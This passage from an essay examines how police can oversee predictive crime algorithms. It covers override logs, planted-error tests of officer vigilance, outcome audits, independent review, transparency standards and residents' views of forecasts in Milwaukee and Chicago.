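There is some evidence from police that it matters whether officers judge risk before or after seeing a map. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people in Milwaukee an interactive crime map in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*. The seven law enforcement participants often accepted the first map they saw, while community members and technical experts were more likely to change the settings and generate other maps. Seven is a small number, and the police may have left the settings alone because the map didn't show what they needed. But if they had marked the risky areas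 themselves beforehand, they would have had something to compare the map with.

Comparing officers' own judgments with a tool's scores could reduce the number of cases that need rechecking. In an invented example, the tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officers judge the same cases without seeing the scores and get 200 wrong, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's. They would disagree with 80 of the tool's wrong scores and 180 of its right ones. By rechecking only these 260 cases, they could find up to 80 percent of the tool's errors. The method works less well if officers and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. Making 1,000 judgments also takes time, so a busy force might do this only for a sample or for the most serious decisions.

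Officers can also log the reasons for each change. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but Green lists this among the mechanisms researchers still need to evaluate. Logs are useful even if they don't improve the original decision. If the Dutch analysts had recorded their changes to the forecasts, their managers would have known whose advice they were following. A log should include the software's original output, the change, and the evidence for it, and the officer should write it before anyone knows the outcome. The log should also cover a sample of accepted scores, so that officers can't avoid the paperwork by accepting every score.

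Warnings alone are not enough to prevent complacency. *RUDI* (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025), a guide for police forces that want to develop algorithms, cites research in which telling users about a system's limits and instructing them to verify its output did not reduce automation bias enough. It recommends letting officers experience the system's failures during training and giving them a clear procedure for challenging its output.

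A force could also regularly plant known errors among the cases officers review to estimate how many real errors they miss, which it can't estimate from an override rate. If it plants 50 and officers find 20, they have detected 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Suppose they also find 20 real errors in the same batch. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones, there were probably around 50 real errors, and officers missed about 30 of them.

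Errors planted to test whether officers catch them must be realistic and must not affect anyone's treatment. Closed cases would be safest, because a false high-risk flag on a current file could send officers to an innocent person's door. Officers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the test could make oversight look better than it normally is. No trial seems to have tested this design with crime forecasts, and the case for it rests mostly on general research on automation.

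### Checking whether oversight works

An outcome audit compares officers' decisions with what happened later. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 600 people, 60 of whom went on to commit serious violence. Suppose officers had lowered the scores of 200 of the 600, and 8 of those 200 later committed serious violence, compared with 52 of the other 400. The rates are 4 and 13 percent, so the officers had recognised many of the less dangerous people. If both rates had been 10 percent, their overrides would have been no better than choosing people at random.

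Police action can distort this comparison. If visits to the 400 people had prevented 36 of the 52 from committing violence, the rate in that group would also be 4 percent. The officers would seem to have added nothing, even though their judgment was good and their visits worked. An audit therefore has to record what the police did in response to each score. For less serious decisions, it can also compare people just above and just below a threshold, as Jabri did with map boxes.

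Audits can also show whether the software was worth using. Sayer and colleagues report that, in an evaluation, Durham's HART was only slightly better than custody sergeants at predicting which suspects were at moderate risk. If the sergeants were almost as good without the tool, the force had little to gain from having them supervise it.

Different people should build and check a model. Sayer and colleagues recommend this but place both groups in the same police project team, so the reviewers could still face pressure to approve the model. Outsiders are more independent but need the code and the list of variables, which Bristol's reviewers never got. A contract or law that gives reviewers access to the data, the model and the log of changes would be more useful than an invitation to comment.

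Someone also needs the power to make an agency stop using an algorithm. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. British police forces have dropped many tools, but often for practical reasons. Durham gave up HART because it lacked the resources to keep refining and updating the model, and costs contributed to Kent's decision to stop using forecasting software. Forces that decide on these grounds can drop an expensive tool and keep a cheaper, less accurate one.

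An outside regulator can take action against a tool without ending its use. In 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office issued an enforcement notice over the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police list that scored people on their likelihood of committing gang-related crimes. The problems included inaccuracy and a lack of transparency, but the force did not decommission the matrix until February 2024. A rule agreed before deployment could lead to faster action. For example, a police force could commit to suspending a tool if fewer than one in ten of its flags turned out to be correct for two consecutive quarters, or if officers found fewer than half of the errors planted to test them. These thresholds would depend on the decision the tool informs, but a project team that has spent years on a model will find it hard to choose them fairly after deployment.

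### What police say about disclosure

Outsiders can't ask for a tool to be reviewed or withdrawn if they don't know it exists. In November 2021, the UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe their algorithms, with a short plain-language part and a more technical one. Its use was voluntary in early 2022, when Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*.

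Most interviewees thought disclosure could build public trust, help forces learn from each other's mistakes, and make developers think about possible harm. One police interviewee said that a force publishing information about a tool must be ready to say whether the tool works. This supports the standard, since a force that can't say so probably shouldn't be using the tool.

Their objections were partly practical. They worried about the workload and about suppliers who would refuse to reveal trade secrets. One police interviewee wanted a glossary to prevent "43 different languages" from emerging, one for each territorial force in England and Wales. Another feared that the public would misunderstand performance figures, as "60% doesn't sound very good at all". That fear is reasonable, but the remedy is to also publish how often the officers' own judgment was right in the same cases. If it was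 right in 50 percent of them, 60 percent would be an improvement.

Some interviewees also worried that criminals could exploit what they learned about the tools. A commercial interviewee mentioned tools that use a few pieces of evidence to predict whether police can solve a case, and said an offender who knew the inputs could be careful about them. The same person didn't expect this with domestic abuse, where emotions run too high. For place-based forecasts, a force can keep tonight's map confidential because a burglar could use it, and still disclose last year's maps and their success rates, which would mainly be useful to a reviewer.

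Zilka and colleagues point out that the volunteers they interviewed may have been more favourable to transparency than most police, and that the study may not reflect the views of chief officers. Chief officers decide whether to use a tool, so their reluctance could matter more than the volunteers' support. The study also covered only people who would write the reports, so it couldn't show whether readers would find what they need.

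Police who followed RUDI, the guide by Sayer and colleagues, would produce much of the information that such reports require. Its four stages are rationale, unification of data, development and implementation. Police start with a written business case that defines the problem, the costs, and the suitable and unsuitable uses of the model. They then document the data and the model on standard cards, including known gaps and the chosen balance between missing dangerous people and flagging harmless ones.

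The guide draws on interviews with an English force that had built a pilot model for ranking suspects. A smaller force then tried the planning stage in eight meetings between April and July 2024. That trial can show whether police find the planning questions usable, but not whether the later stages lead to better models or better oversight. Sayer and colleagues write that keeping a human decision-maker in the loop can reduce the risks from wrong flags, an assumption that Green disputes. Under both proposals, a force should justify a tool in advance. In RUDI, police and their project partners assess the justification, whereas Green wants the public or its representatives to be able to refuse the tool.

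### What residents ask of forecasts

Residents often want to discuss matters other than a model's accuracy, such as its purpose. Haque and colleagues spoke with 39 community members, 14 technical experts and the seven law enforcement participants after each had used the Milwaukee map. The map showed robbery, larceny and vehicle theft as coloured areas, and users could change how far each recorded crime affected its surroundings. Community members learned from this that a hotspot depends partly on the settings someone chooses. They also questioned the tool's purpose, which they felt did not match the public's interest.

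The police participants mainly wanted a more useful map. They looked for district boundaries and connections between crimes rather than the local hotspots the software highlighted. Both groups gave useful criticism, but a review panel of only police and developers would probably have improved the map without discussing whether the city should have it.

People who agree that a forecast reveals bias may still want opposite things done about it. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people about an algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had developed but no police department had deployed. The interviewees were mostly from the Chicago area and included members of community organisations, researchers and public sector workers. The algorithm's developers had found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, while arrests in poorer areas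 fell without a matching fall in crime. They interpreted this as bias in enforcement and recommended distributing patrols according to need.

Some interviewees wanted to use the finding to reform patrols. Others saw it as a reason to reject predictive policing, or to treat crime as a result of social conditions and put resources into repairing families and communities. More powerful participants could use it to defend their own authority. People can accept the finding and still disagree about what to do. If poorer areas receive too little police attention, one resident may want more patrols, while another may prefer to spend the money on housing because they expect more patrols to bring more stops.

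The interviews don't show how common each view is among Chicago's residents. Ziosi and Pruss found many participants through referrals, and only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. But the participants' disagreement matters for Green's public review, because a reviewing body that can judge only a forecast's accuracy and bias can't consider the objection that the city should spend the money on something else. The reviewing body needs the authority to compare the forecast with other ways of reducing crime, and to reject it even if the model works.
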